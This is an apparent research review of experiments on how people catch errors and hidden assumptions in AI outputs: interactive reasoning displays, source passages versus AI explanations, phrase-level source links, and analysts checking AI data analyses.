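The short version produced 208 reports, of which only 47 concerned choices that were open. Despite the instructions, another 143 concerned matters that the card had settled. The short version also missed important questions. One card required the code to reject collisions containing a certain type of jet (a spray of particles), but did not specify whether to check all the jets or only those that had passed earlier tests. The long version reported this omission in nine of its ten runs on that card, and the short version only once.

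Records of longer projects contain many more choices. *Atlas* (2026) describes a display of the options that a research agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. In its study with 14 participants, the agent postponed or ruled out an average of 28 options per run. Few people would read all of these, so the order matters. Criticality puts the assumptions with the most support from the document first, and AssumptionMiner colours its cards by a severity that the model assigns. Neither method reflects how much the answer would change under an alternative assumption, which a system can establish only by running the alternative.

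Users can also add an assumption to the request. Hammad and Nojiri rewrote the top quark card to specify the closest jet, and the code then used the correct jet in all ten runs. They also added the code's earlier assumption to the request by making the plot's range an official rule for selecting data. With the smaller of the two models they tested, the new card led to a different error in all ten runs, a wrong limit for particles called muons. This time the tracer revealed the error in every run and the critique caught it in nine.

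## Stepping through an AI's reasoning: experiments on interactive explanations

A list of assumptions shows an AI's choices separately from the work that follows them, while other designs show the work itself, one step at a time. Language models write out their reasoning as "chain-of-thought" text, and several research groups have turned that text into diagrams or pages that readers can navigate.

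Many evaluations of these designs do not measure how many errors people catch. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool for diagnosing faulty reasoning, and evaluates it with a technical test, two case studies and 16 interviews. *ReTrace* (2025) compares two interactive views with raw text by measuring comprehension, trust and workload. Zhou and colleagues did measure error detection in a classroom experiment with 125 undergraduates.

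### Four versions of one solution

The experiment used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard test set for language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, wrote a solution to each problem and tagged every fact, step and calculation. In some solutions, it planted an error at a known step. A second pass turned each tagged solution into one of four formats, so all four presented the same reasoning and errors.

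In one problem, a bathroom floor is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 six-inch tiles long, and the reader needs its area in square feet. The plain text version works through this in sentences. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, which is 5 feet. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, which is 10 feet. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

The graph version has two panels. The left panel shows the problem and a short summary of it, including "Width: 10 tiles × 6 inches". In the right panel, an arrow marked "÷12" leads from a box reading "60 in" to one reading "5 ft". A parallel row does the same for the length, and the two rows meet at "50 sq ft". The reader presses buttons to reveal the next step or go back, and each quantity has the same colour in both panels.

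Suppose the solution divided the length by 10 instead of 12, giving 12 feet and an area of 60 square feet. A reader of the text has to notice one wrong number in a sentence, while the graph shows an arrow marked "÷10" near one marked "÷12". If the solution left out the step that converts the length, the lower row would be one box shorter than the upper one.

The other two formats have the same summary and colours. One breaks the text into highlighted blocks that the reader plays through in order. The other shows the solution as lines of simple code, such as "width_feet = width_inches / 12", beside a panel that tracks each value.

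All three formats were interactive mostly in that readers controlled the pace. Readers could inspect the reasoning but not vary it. For example, they could not change the tile size and see how the area changed.

### More faulty steps found

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 students and randomly assigned each one a format to use in judging ten solutions. For every solution they marked as wrong, students typed in the step where the error occurred. The researchers excluded four students who finished unusually quickly or slowly.

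| | Plain text | Highlighted steps | Code-like lines | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Difference from text | Reference | p = 0.047 | p = 0.023 | p = 0.003 |
| Error localisation | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Difference from text | Reference | p = 0.045 | p = 0.021 | p < 0.001 |
| Mean time per solution | 64.7 seconds | 59.5 seconds | 60.1 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

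Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three interactive formats, so the experiment does not show that a graph is better than highlighted text. No pair of formats differed significantly in time either. The largest gap was 6.8 seconds, and the times within each group had a standard deviation of around 40 seconds. Users of the interactive formats were therefore more accurate without taking noticeably longer, but the formats did not clearly save time.

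Overall accuracy is weak evidence here, since rejecting all ten solutions would have scored 90%. But it does put limits on the detection rate. The text group's rate was 71% if everyone judged the one correct solution correctly, and 82% if nobody did. The same calculation gives between 84% and 95% for the graph group. Graph users in this sample therefore caught more of the wrong solutions, however either group judged the correct one, though they may also have been more suspicious in general.

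Suspicion explains much less of the gap in error localisation. The text group missed at most 29% of the wrong solutions. If they had rejected those too and picked a step at random, they would have found the error at most a quarter of the time, because every solution had at least four steps. That would add about 7 percentage points to their localisation score, but the graph group was 19 points ahead. A student with a vague doubt about one step would guess better than chance, so the gain could exceed 7 points. Even so, the graph group probably understood better where the solutions went wrong.

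The answer format could explain some of that gap. Students had to name a step, which is easier when the page splits the solution into boxes or blocks. A student who spotted the division error in a paragraph but miscounted the steps would be marked wrong.

The paper's statistics also contain errors. It prints the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for the overall tests of accuracy, localisation and time, but three different measures would almost never agree to two decimal places. If the groups were about equal in size, the pairwise comparisons imply a value of roughly 12 or 13 for accuracy and at least 17 for localisation. The printed value therefore probably belongs to accuracy, and the correct value for localisation would be stronger evidence of a difference. The paper also reports a Mann–Whitney result of U = 300.8 for localisation with highlighted steps, which is impossible because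 U is always a whole number or ends in .5. The large difference between text and graph is unlikely to depend on these errors, but the results for highlighted steps are only just significant and deserve less confidence until someone reruns the analysis.

### What came with the buttons

The interactive formats differed from plain text in at least four ways: a two-panel layout, a summary of the problem, colours that followed each quantity, and controls for stepping through the solution. Only the controls are interactive, and a printed page could include the other three features.

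The summary also adds content. If a solution misreads the problem and uses 12 tiles instead of 10, a student with the summary can check the number against a second, clearer copy, while the text group had only the original wording. This line alone could explain some of the improvement credited to interactivity.

One comparison suggests that revealing steps one at a time was not essential. Zhou and colleagues describe the code-like format as the exception to the step-by-step display, yet its users scored slightly higher than those with highlighted steps. Among graph users, 97% rated the step-by-step presentation neutral or positive, compared with 57% of those with the code-like format. The code-like group gave the lowest ratings but was still more accurate than the text group. This is only a hint, because the code-like format had its own playback controls and differed in other ways too.

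A cleaner experiment would add a static copy of the graph page, with the same boxes, colours and summary but no buttons. If people caught as many errors with it, designers could drop the animation and keep the diagram. Another group could use a graph that lets them change a number and see the result, which would test the effect of varying the numbers as well as inspecting them.

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took more care to keep the content constant. Their system has a model build a map of the argument for an answer, with premises, intermediate conclusions and objections. It then produces both a text explanation and an interactive graph from that map. In an experiment with 204 people, the graph improved trust calibration (how well people's trust matches whether the AI is right) on verbal reasoning tasks but worsened it on visual reasoning tasks.

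People found the graph more demanding and less satisfying on the verbal tasks, where it helped, and more engaging and helpful on the visual tasks, where it made things worse. The graph also had expandable branches and text that appeared on hovering, so this experiment does not separate the effect of interactivity from that of layout either. It does show that the benefit of a graph depends on the task, so generalizing from arithmetic is risky.

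Extra structure can also make errors harder to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people evaluated reasoning in six formats, including ordinary step-by-step text, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller subproblems, and a general template applied to the problem. Participants preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in ordinary step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they more often reported errors in correct reasoning. They also trusted these formats highly and were less willing to verify them.

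That result doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of the graph, because the two experiments changed different things. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same steps, whereas a plan or a template adds material for the reader to understand and check. A sensible plan may also make a faulty calculation underneath it look more credible. The materials used by Lim and colleagues were also unbalanced, because six of their 42 faulty solutions were answers to factual questions, and these appeared only in the subproblem and template formats. If factual errors were harder to spot, those two formats would look worse in the combined results, which is one reason the researchers also report each type of task separately.

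### The same information, with and without exploration

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) came closer to testing interaction by itself. It presents a tool for people who have to review thousands of AI explanations, in this case of answers to questions about images. The tool rates each explanation with three automatic scores. One is the share of the explanation's visual claims that a second AI model confirms from the picture.

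ExCritique shows the distribution of each score and a map that places similar examples close together. Dragging across part of a distribution filters the map. In the paper's example, the user keeps only wrong answers and selects a range on each of the three scores, which leaves 11 cases. In one of these, the AI had to compare two solutions containing green particles and wrongly judged their concentrations to be equal. Its explanation still scored a perfect 1.00 for how strongly it favoured the chosen answer over the alternatives.

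The comparison interface resembled a spreadsheet with sortable rows. It showed the same kinds of information, including images, explanations, scores and supporting details, but lacked the interactive filters and linked views. Sixteen AI researchers and practitioners used both interfaces, with a different dataset in each. They had ten minutes per interface to find as many problems as they could in the explanations or scores.

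| | Spreadsheet | ExCritique | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples explored | 5.56 | 6.25 | 0.312 |
| Potential problems identified | 1.69 | 2.44 | 0.04 |
| Understanding of explanation quality (median out of 7) | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.015 |
| Efficiency of evaluation | Reference | No significant difference | 0.150 |
| Trust in the automatic scores | Reference | No significant difference | 0.254 |

People reported 0.75 more problems on average with ExCritique (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47). They did not open significantly more examples, so the difference probably came from choosing better ones. One participant could find cases with a particular combination of high and low scores "with two clicks", whereas the spreadsheet required tedious scrolling.

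Hossain and colleagues counted a problem whenever a participant raised a concern. They acknowledge that these were participants' judgements and not verified errors, and the count therefore includes both real problems and false alarms. Participants flagged about 39% of the examples they opened with ExCritique and 30% with the spreadsheet. ExCritique may have helped them choose examples with problems, or it may have made them more willing to complain.

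The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of interaction either. ExCritique has five preset filters for particular combinations of scores. One finds explanations that score well on everything, and the other four find likely problems, such as explanations that mention many relevant concepts but make visual claims the image does not support. Those four also serve as advice about where to look, so a spreadsheet with a note listing the same combinations might have closed some of the gap.

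The tool also helps with a different task, choosing which of many outputs to examine, whereas Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when someone steps through a single solution. A map of thousands of explanations would be of little use to a manager with one survey summary, but it might help an auditor reviewing a company's AI reports.

### Missing steps and misread facts

Neither experiment included planted assumptions of the kind this report mainly covers. The closest errors are missing steps and context value errors, two of the nine error types in the mathematics problems. The nine types match a classification in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A missing step leaves out something the solution needs, such as converting the length to feet. A context value error uses a figure that does not match the problem, such as 12 tiles instead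 of 10.

Zhou and colleagues break the results down by error type in an appendix. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats for any of the nine types, though it tended to be higher with the interactive formats for most of them. They take this as a sign that the benefit is general, but the data are also compatible with a benefit for only some types.

Each student saw one solution of each type, so each format has only about 31 judgements per type. If the graph raised detection of missing steps from 73.5% to 85.6%, as in the overall results, a comparison with plain text would have about a one-in-five chance of reaching significance. The graph would have to raise detection to about 97% for the comparison to have the usual 80% chance.

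These tests also compare formats only within each error type, so they do not establish whether students caught missing steps as often as arithmetic slips. Designers of assumption displays would most like to know this. Testing it would require giving each student several solutions with each type of error, matched for difficulty.

AI models are not a good substitute for that evidence. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on wrong solutions, it detected an error in 94% of those with a missing step and 99% of those with a context value error, but only 68% of those with a calculation error. People who check AI output often start with the arithmetic, so the order could easily be reversed for them. All the solutions in the test were also wrong, so a model that tends to report errors would score well.

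A hidden assumption is harder to catch than a context value error or even a missing step, because nothing on the page contradicts it. A context value error contradicts a number printed on the same page. In the missing step example, the question asks for square feet, so anyone who follows the units can tell that a conversion is missing.

### From bathroom tiles to survey ratings

In the tile problem, all the versions treat the tiles as touching, but real floors have gaps filled with grout. If each tile and its gap took up 6.25 inches, the floor would measure about 54 square feet instead of 50. A student could follow every box in the graph and confirm every calculation without thinking about grout. Ignoring the gaps is right for a school exercise, but someone ordering underfloor heating would need to know about them.

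The participants could also solve most of the problems without the explanation, an advantage that readers of data reports lack. They were undergraduates who had taken mathematics beyond high school, and the problems were meant for children. Zhou and colleagues argue that checking is a different skill from solving, as reviewing code differs from writing it, and that the designs should carry over to areas such as spreadsheet analysis. That is plausible for calculation errors. But a student who gets 50 in their head knows that 60 is wrong before looking for the faulty step, whereas a manager cannot average 5,000 survey responses in their head.

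Length is another difference. The solutions had four to seven steps, which fit on one screen. People in the design study for Graphionale complained about having to drag to get around large diagrams, and one suggested at most three or four layers of three to five boxes each. An analysis with dozens of choices would need to hide most of them behind a click, and readers would have to know which ones to open.

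A graph of the average reported for the five survey responses from earlier would have boxes for 4, 5, 3 and 1, an arrow from them to their sum, 13, and an arrow marked "÷4" from 13 to 3.25. If the system had divided by five while claiming to ignore the blank, the reader could easily find the error, because "÷5" would appear beside four boxes. But unless the designer gave the blank its own box, a manager would notice how it had been treated only if they remembered that there had been five responses and wondered why there were four boxes.

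## Source passages and AI explanations beside an answer

A reader can also check an AI's answer without following its reasoning, by comparing it with the document or data it came from. Commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM already support this by attaching citations that link to the source. As *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out, the reader still has to decide whether the cited text supports the statement.

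Designers can help people check an answer by picking out the relevant source passages or by having an AI model explain why the answer is right. Irons and colleagues compared both kinds of help with the plain source document and found that the explanation made people much worse at noticing wrong answers.

### Three kinds of help with the same answers

The experiment used three news articles about threatened animals. An AI model extracted five answers from each: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatens the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The 162 participants, recruited online from the American public, marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect.

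The wrong answers were hard to spot without the source. The researchers asked the same model for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail. One article's main finding was that leaving carrion out for predators cut predation on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

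Each participant had one kind of help, which opened in a side panel. A third saw the whole article and could search it. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a standard search algorithm ranked as most similar to the question and answer. The rest saw an explanation written by an AI model. The last two groups could not open the article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
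| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Mean time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Neither overall accuracy (p = 0.08) nor confidence differed significantly between the groups. People worked fastest with the AI explanation, but they also accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were correct. Comparing the groups only on accuracy, confidence and time would miss this problem and make the AI explanation look like the best choice.

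### The detection rates behind the averages

The first two rows of the table are enough to estimate how many wrong answers each group caught. Correct answers that people accepted count towards both accuracy and acceptance, so subtracting acceptance from accuracy leaves only the wrong answers, which made up 30% of the total:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × detection rate − 0.3 × (1 − detection rate)

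Rearranging this gives:

detection rate = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6

For the group with the AI explanation, that is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6, or about 41%. Adding the two rates instead of subtracting them gives the false alarm rate:

false alarm rate = 1 − (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) ÷ 1.4

| Derived from the published averages | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
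| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

These figures are estimates, partly because the 30% share of wrong answers was an average, and 30% of 15 answers is 4.5. The explanation group's detection rate would be 39% with four wrong answers and 41% with five, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact share.

In the paper's own test on the wrong answers alone, the explanation group also did significantly worse than both the article group (an effect of 1.18 standard deviations) and the passage group (1.78). Dividing the derived gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points by those effects implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of 23 to 28 points, which is plausible for people who each judged only four or five wrong answers.

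The explanation group's overall accuracy was only about 5 points lower than the article group's, even though it caught 33 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Missing those wrong answers lowered its accuracy by about 10 points, but it also mistakenly rejected 7 points fewer of the correct answers. Because correct answers were more than twice as common, this raised its accuracy by about 5 points.

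Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If 5% of the answers were wrong and the derived rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 95% for the explanation group, 90% for the article group and 84% for the passage group. Yet the explanation group would still accept more than twice as many wrong answers as the article group and three times as many as the passage group.

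The d' values are similar, which suggests that the explanation mainly made people less suspicious and hardly changed their ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones. The explanation group's value is rough, however, because when the false alarm rate is near zero, small changes in it have a large effect on d'.

The AI's explanations may also account for some of that apparent ability to spot errors. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, but for some of the wrong answers it explained why the answer was incorrect, and the researchers kept those explanations. A participant who followed every explanation without thinking would have caught exactly those errors and rejected almost no correct answers, which is close to what this group did.

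### Fetching evidence and recommending a verdict

Irons and colleagues explain the result with earlier research on automation. Automating information gathering often improves people's performance, but automating decisions can make them disengage, learn less about the situation and miss the machine's errors. The retrieved passages only supplied information, whereas the AI explanation also recommended a verdict.

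The instructions probably strengthened that recommendation by telling participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, the model that extracted the answers, GPT-OSS-20B, also wrote the explanations, and it was prompted to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Someone who believes an independent checker has approved an answer has a fairly good reason to accept it. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people mistake a one-sided justification for a check, and a more balanced explanation might do less harm. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that argue both for and against an answer.

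Participants given explanations had more trust in the AI that had supplied the answers, but they did not trust the explanations more than other participants trusted the article or the passages. Across all three groups, people who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers (r = 0.57). Trust may have led them to accept the answers, or they may have concluded that the AI was good because they had accepted many of its answers.

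The harm was concentrated in longer answers. In an unplanned, exploratory analysis, the researchers separated the short answers (the location and the technology) from those that listed or summarised several points. The kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy on the short answers. On the lists and summaries, people with the explanation were significantly less accurate than people with the whole article (p = 0.02), and they accepted far more answers than either other group. The passage group was also less accurate than the article group, but not significantly (p = 0.08). This result matters for AI-written reports because they consist largely of lists and summaries.

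Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on. Irons and colleagues speculate that people with too little text to confirm an answer preferred to reject it, which would explain the passage group's higher false alarm rate. The search may have made this worse because it retrieved paragraphs resembling the answer on the screen, so a wrong answer could bring up the paragraphs most similar to the mistake.

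*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested another document tool with eight people, comparing retrieved passages with a minimal set of source text meant to account for the answer. The participants had a related complaint about the retrieved passages, which one said looked "more like a search result than provenance". The study measured how useful people found each kind of support, not how many errors they caught.

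All the derived rates apply to people who looked at the help they were given. Irons and colleagues excluded an article's results if the participant didn't open its PDF, or opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of its five answers. They replaced anyone who lost two or more articles to these rules or to a minimum time limit. People who never look would presumably catch fewer errors. But the participants had little stake in the data, and professional curators might be harder to persuade.

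### When readers have the evidence as well

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists several other experiments in which AI explanations persuaded people regardless of whether the AI was right. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people judge the AI's answers to questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. With an explanation, people agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw only its answer. They also recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% without an explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so people could check the explanation against the question, whereas the people who saw explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues had no article to check them against.

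In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave all 208 participants access to the evidence and varied the explanation. Participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics". An AI system predicted whether each claim was true and gave its certainty as a percentage. Four of the eight predictions were wrong. Participants could click to see two excerpts that the system had used, then chose whether to use the prediction or do more research.

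One group saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of what made the system more or less certain. The control group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong predictions used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

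Use of the predictions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.164), and the explanations did not affect the use of wrong predictions differently from the use of correct ones. People who saw the verdict explained used 4 percentage points more of the wrong predictions than the control group. If every judgement is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 4 points fewer to 12 points more. A small harmful effect is therefore possible, but one as large as the 33-point loss derived above is very unlikely in this setting.

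The explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence, perhaps because some found enough in the explanation or in a single excerpt. Still, all but three of the 208 participants opened some evidence, whereas links to outside web pages usually get few clicks.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Irons and colleagues compared people who had only an explanation with people who had only the article or passages from it. Warren and colleagues instead compared people who had the evidence and an explanation with people who had only the evidence. The results can both be true if explanations do harm mainly when readers cannot check them.

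| | Irons and colleagues | Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source text beside the explanation | None | Two excerpts |
| Wrong outputs | About 30% | 50% |
| Certainty shown | No | Yes, as a percentage |
| Alternative to accepting | Mark the answer as incorrect | Do more research |
| Presented to participants as | A check by a different AI | The system's reasons for its prediction |

The wording of the explanations may also matter. Warren and colleagues used explanations that quoted the excerpts, sometimes including text that contradicted the system's verdict. For example, the system judged the tea bag claim to be true, but its explanation of uncertainty quoted a passage containing the words "not all tea bags". One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations built around evidence make such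 contradictions easier to see.

The system's wrong predictions were also fairly easy to refute. For three of the four, an excerpt clearly contradicted the verdict. For example, the system judged it false that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, but one of its two excerpts called this "fair to say". The fourth was about the issues that matter most to college students, and the published materials list the system's verdict as true in one place and false in another. If participants saw both verdicts, they had an obvious reason for doubt.

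The option to do more research also encouraged caution, because choosing it carried no penalty. The control group declined to use 27% of the correct predictions, three times the false alarm rate derived for people who had the whole article in the other experiment. People could choose to do more research without thinking the prediction was wrong, so the rates at which they declined predictions are not directly comparable with detection and false alarm rates.

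Warren and colleagues did not include a group without evidence, so their experiment cannot show that the evidence is what protected people. A direct test would give people the same answers with passages, with an explanation, or with both. Some tools already provide both. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, which retrieves three supporting paragraphs for each extracted answer and offers an AI explanation on request.

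People can misjudge evidence even when they have it. Participants could open the excerpts with a click, but they still used more than a third of the wrong predictions. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of quality. Several judged an excerpt credible because it contained statistics. That habit would be risky with an AI-written data report, where every paragraph contains statistics.

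### Linking each phrase to its source

A reader shown an excerpt still has to find the relevant words in it. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) reduces that work by linking individual phrases of a summary to phrases in the source. Its interface shows an AI summary of a medical record beside the doctor's original note. Hovering over "an abnormal heart sound" in the summary highlights the technical description of a heart murmur in the note. A phrase with no basis in the note should have either no link or a link to a passage that contradicts it.

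The researchers recruited 21 people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council, and analysed the results of the 20 who finished. Each person answered four questions about records whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors and four about records whose summaries doctors had checked. They had the links for half the questions in each set. Each question had five options, and an answer was correct only if it included all the right ones and no others, so a random guess would be correct about 3% of the time.

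| | Without links | With links | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summary with errors | 12.5% | 70% | < 0.001 |
| Correct answers, checked summary | 75% | 90% | 0.08 |
| Mean time, summary with errors | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes | < 0.001 |
| Mean time, all eight questions | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes | < 0.001 |

Twenty people answered two questions in each condition, so the first row represents 5 correct answers out of 40 without links and 28 out of 40 with them. The statistical test treated the 40 answers as independent, although each person gave two of them. A difference this large would almost certainly still be significant in a test that accounted for this.

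The low score without links is surprising because the note was on the same screen and was typically only about 300 words long. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with a whole article caught about 74% of the wrong answers. They were asked to judge each answer, whereas readers of the medical summaries were trying to answer a question about the patient, which they could do from the summary without ever comparing it with the note. Most people who read AI summaries at work are in the same position. The medical questions were also deliberately tricky, and each concerned a point where the summary and the note disagreed, so the links led straight to the problem.

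People's confidence in their answers did not differ significantly with and without links (p = 0.44), even though without links they answered seven out of eight questions about the faulty summaries incorrectly.

The links can be wrong too. A language model created them after writing the summary, so they do not show how it produced the summary. Medical experts reviewed 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a false link could lead a reader to believe the source supports a claim when it does not. Doctors can correct summaries and links by hand, but this typically took 10 to 25 minutes per record.

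In a later study of a similar design, *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman had 46 clinicians try an interface that links each sentence of a summary to the most similar sentence in the record. The clinicians rated its usability at 86 out of 100, and one said it made the summary "much easier to trust", but the study did not measure whether people found errors. The system classifies a sentence as verified if its similarity score is at least 0.70. But similar sentences can have opposite meanings, as in "the patient reports chest pain" and "the patient denies chest pain".

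### Linking each number to the data

A data report needs a different kind of link, because a figure such as an average does not appear in the source. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes articles in which small programs generate quantitative phrases. Hovering over a phrase highlights the data that its program used.

One example article compares methods of processing text and describes training time as growing from 67 to 106 seconds. Both numbers come from a table, and a program chooses the word "growing" by comparing them. If the second number were smaller, the word would be "shrinking". Victor's reactive documents also changed their wording with the numbers, but their author had to program every connection by hand.

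In this system, one AI agent marks the phrases that a program could calculate from the data. For each phrase the author selects, a second agent writes the program, and the system runs it to see whether it reproduces the phrase. If the result differs, the system tries again. If the mismatch persists, the author's text may contain a mistake. The author then inspects the highlighted data and accepts or rejects the program.

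Piscitelli and colleagues tested the agent that writes the programs, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but did not test readers. The agent succeeded in 74.9% of cases when it was given the phrase to reproduce and in 57.1% when it was not. It handled most simple lookups, maximums and minimums, but failed on every ranking. Current models would probably do better.

Some programs produced the right number for the wrong reason. The researchers found these by changing the data and checking whether the output changed as it should. In one case, a program meant to look up the time for a model called LSTM used the row for another model, LSTM2, which happened to contain the same value. A reader who compared only the numbers would miss the mistake. The highlighting could reveal it, but only to a reader who noticed that the wrong row was highlighted.

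The link also covers only part of what a sentence claims. The same example includes the claim that one method is "significantly better" than another. A program chooses the word "better" by comparing two accuracy scores, but "significantly" is ordinary text with no link. Whether the difference is significant depends on the choice of statistical test or threshold. Piscitelli and colleagues acknowledge that such qualifiers are hard to calculate because their meaning can be subjective.

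### Choices that have no source passage

A statement can match its source and still depend on an assumption. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, asked four commercial AI systems for a fictional company's revenue in one quarter. The source document gave "total revenue" as $847.2 million, and one system gave the same figure as "revenue". A link to the source sentence would confirm the number, but a user who wanted the revenue from only one part of the business would still have the wrong figure. A question such as "Is the company doing well?" involves a larger choice, because the system has to decide what counts as doing well.

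Links can reveal an assumption indirectly when the dataset is small. In the survey example, hovering over the average of 3.25 would highlight the ratings 4, 5, 3 and 1 and leave the blank unmarked. A manager looking at five rows might notice the gap and ask about it. With 5,000 responses, she would see a long highlighted column and probably check a few values, all of them accurate. The links couldn't show her the company's rule about blanks, because that rule is not in the survey file.

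None of the experiments in this section tested whether people notice a defensible choice that does not suit them. The wrong answers that Irons and colleagues created contradicted the article, and the wrong predictions in Warren and colleagues' experiment were wrong about whether a claim was true. The faulty medical summaries either contradicted the doctor's note or went beyond it. The high detection rate with three passages and the large gain from phrase links are therefore weak evidence of how often people would notice such a choice.

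Sarkar and colleagues propose that interfaces should show how a source supports a statement. A label could mark the statement as a direct quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction, or a deduction that holds only under an assumption. They argue that marking a statement only as "supported" may discourage readers from asking how the source supports it. With their labels, the manager would see that 3.25 depends on an assumption about blanks, while the number of responses is a plain count.

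It is hard to decide which assumptions to label, since almost any inference depends on something unstated. For example, if the source says that a cat sat on the mat, concluding that an animal sat there assumes that a cat is an animal. If an interface marked every such step, readers would overlook the one about blanks. Sarkar and colleagues want the smallest set of labels that people can apply consistently and readers find useful, but they have not yet tested one with readers.

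## How analysts, business users and novices check AI data analyses

A source link leads back to the data, but there can be many steps of analysis between the data and the answer. To check those steps, people can read the code, open the tables it produced, look at charts or read the AI's description of its work. Studies of data analysts, marketing staff and people with no training in making charts suggest that these materials mainly help readers who already know enough to recognise a mistake.

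### Following the procedure or inspecting the data

The early study *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* asked 22 employees of a large software company to check work by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a version of ChatGPT that could run code. All had some experience of data analysis, but 13 had at most basic programming skills. The researchers built a tool that showed the AI's explanation, its code, a table for each major step and a summary chart of each table. Participants could sort and filter the tables but could not ask the AI anything.

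In the scenario for each task, an intern had asked the AI a question and was unsure about the answer. Eight of the ten answers contained a real error made by the AI. All participants had already seen an error in a practice task, so they expected to find some.

Participants checked the AI's analyses in two ways. They followed the procedure to learn what the AI had done, reading the explanation and code and opening tables to confirm particular steps. They inspected the data to judge whether the numbers made sense, consulting the code mainly to trace the source of a strange value. They started with the procedure in 41 of 52 checks. After noticing a possible problem, they turned to the data next in 17 of 31 cases.

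One software engineer used both routes to catch an error in a list of the five top-rated Nivea products, a task that the Toronto and Microsoft experiment also used. While following the procedure, the engineer noticed that the AI's analysis had left out products sold as "Nivea Men", then filtered the original table by brand and spot-checked individual products.

A program manager missed an error in an AI's count of items that customers had bought in November and returned. The AI had counted units instead of distinct products. The manager looked through the orders, then used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, and accepted the result because it matched. But the expected answer was based partly on the AI's own reading of the question, so the match showed only that the AI had done what it described.

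The paper gives no detection rate, but its appendix lists the stages of all 52 checks. According to this list, participants noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of faulty analyses (72%) and 6 of the 13 checks of correct ones (46%). These are not true detection and false alarm rates, because a participant could worry about the wrong thing or dismiss a valid concern. The appendix also omits at least one concern that the main text describes. Still, the 46% figure suggests that participants' concerns came partly from general wariness.

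Participants often noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. One question was which hotels had a worse ranking than in 2021. The AI said it assumed that a column called "2021" held each hotel's rank that year, but the column was only a flag. Five of the six people who checked this answer noticed a possible problem. The researchers did not control which answers stated assumptions, so this error may have been easier to find for other reasons. The assumption was also easy to check by looking at the column, which would not work for the company's rule about blanks in the survey example.

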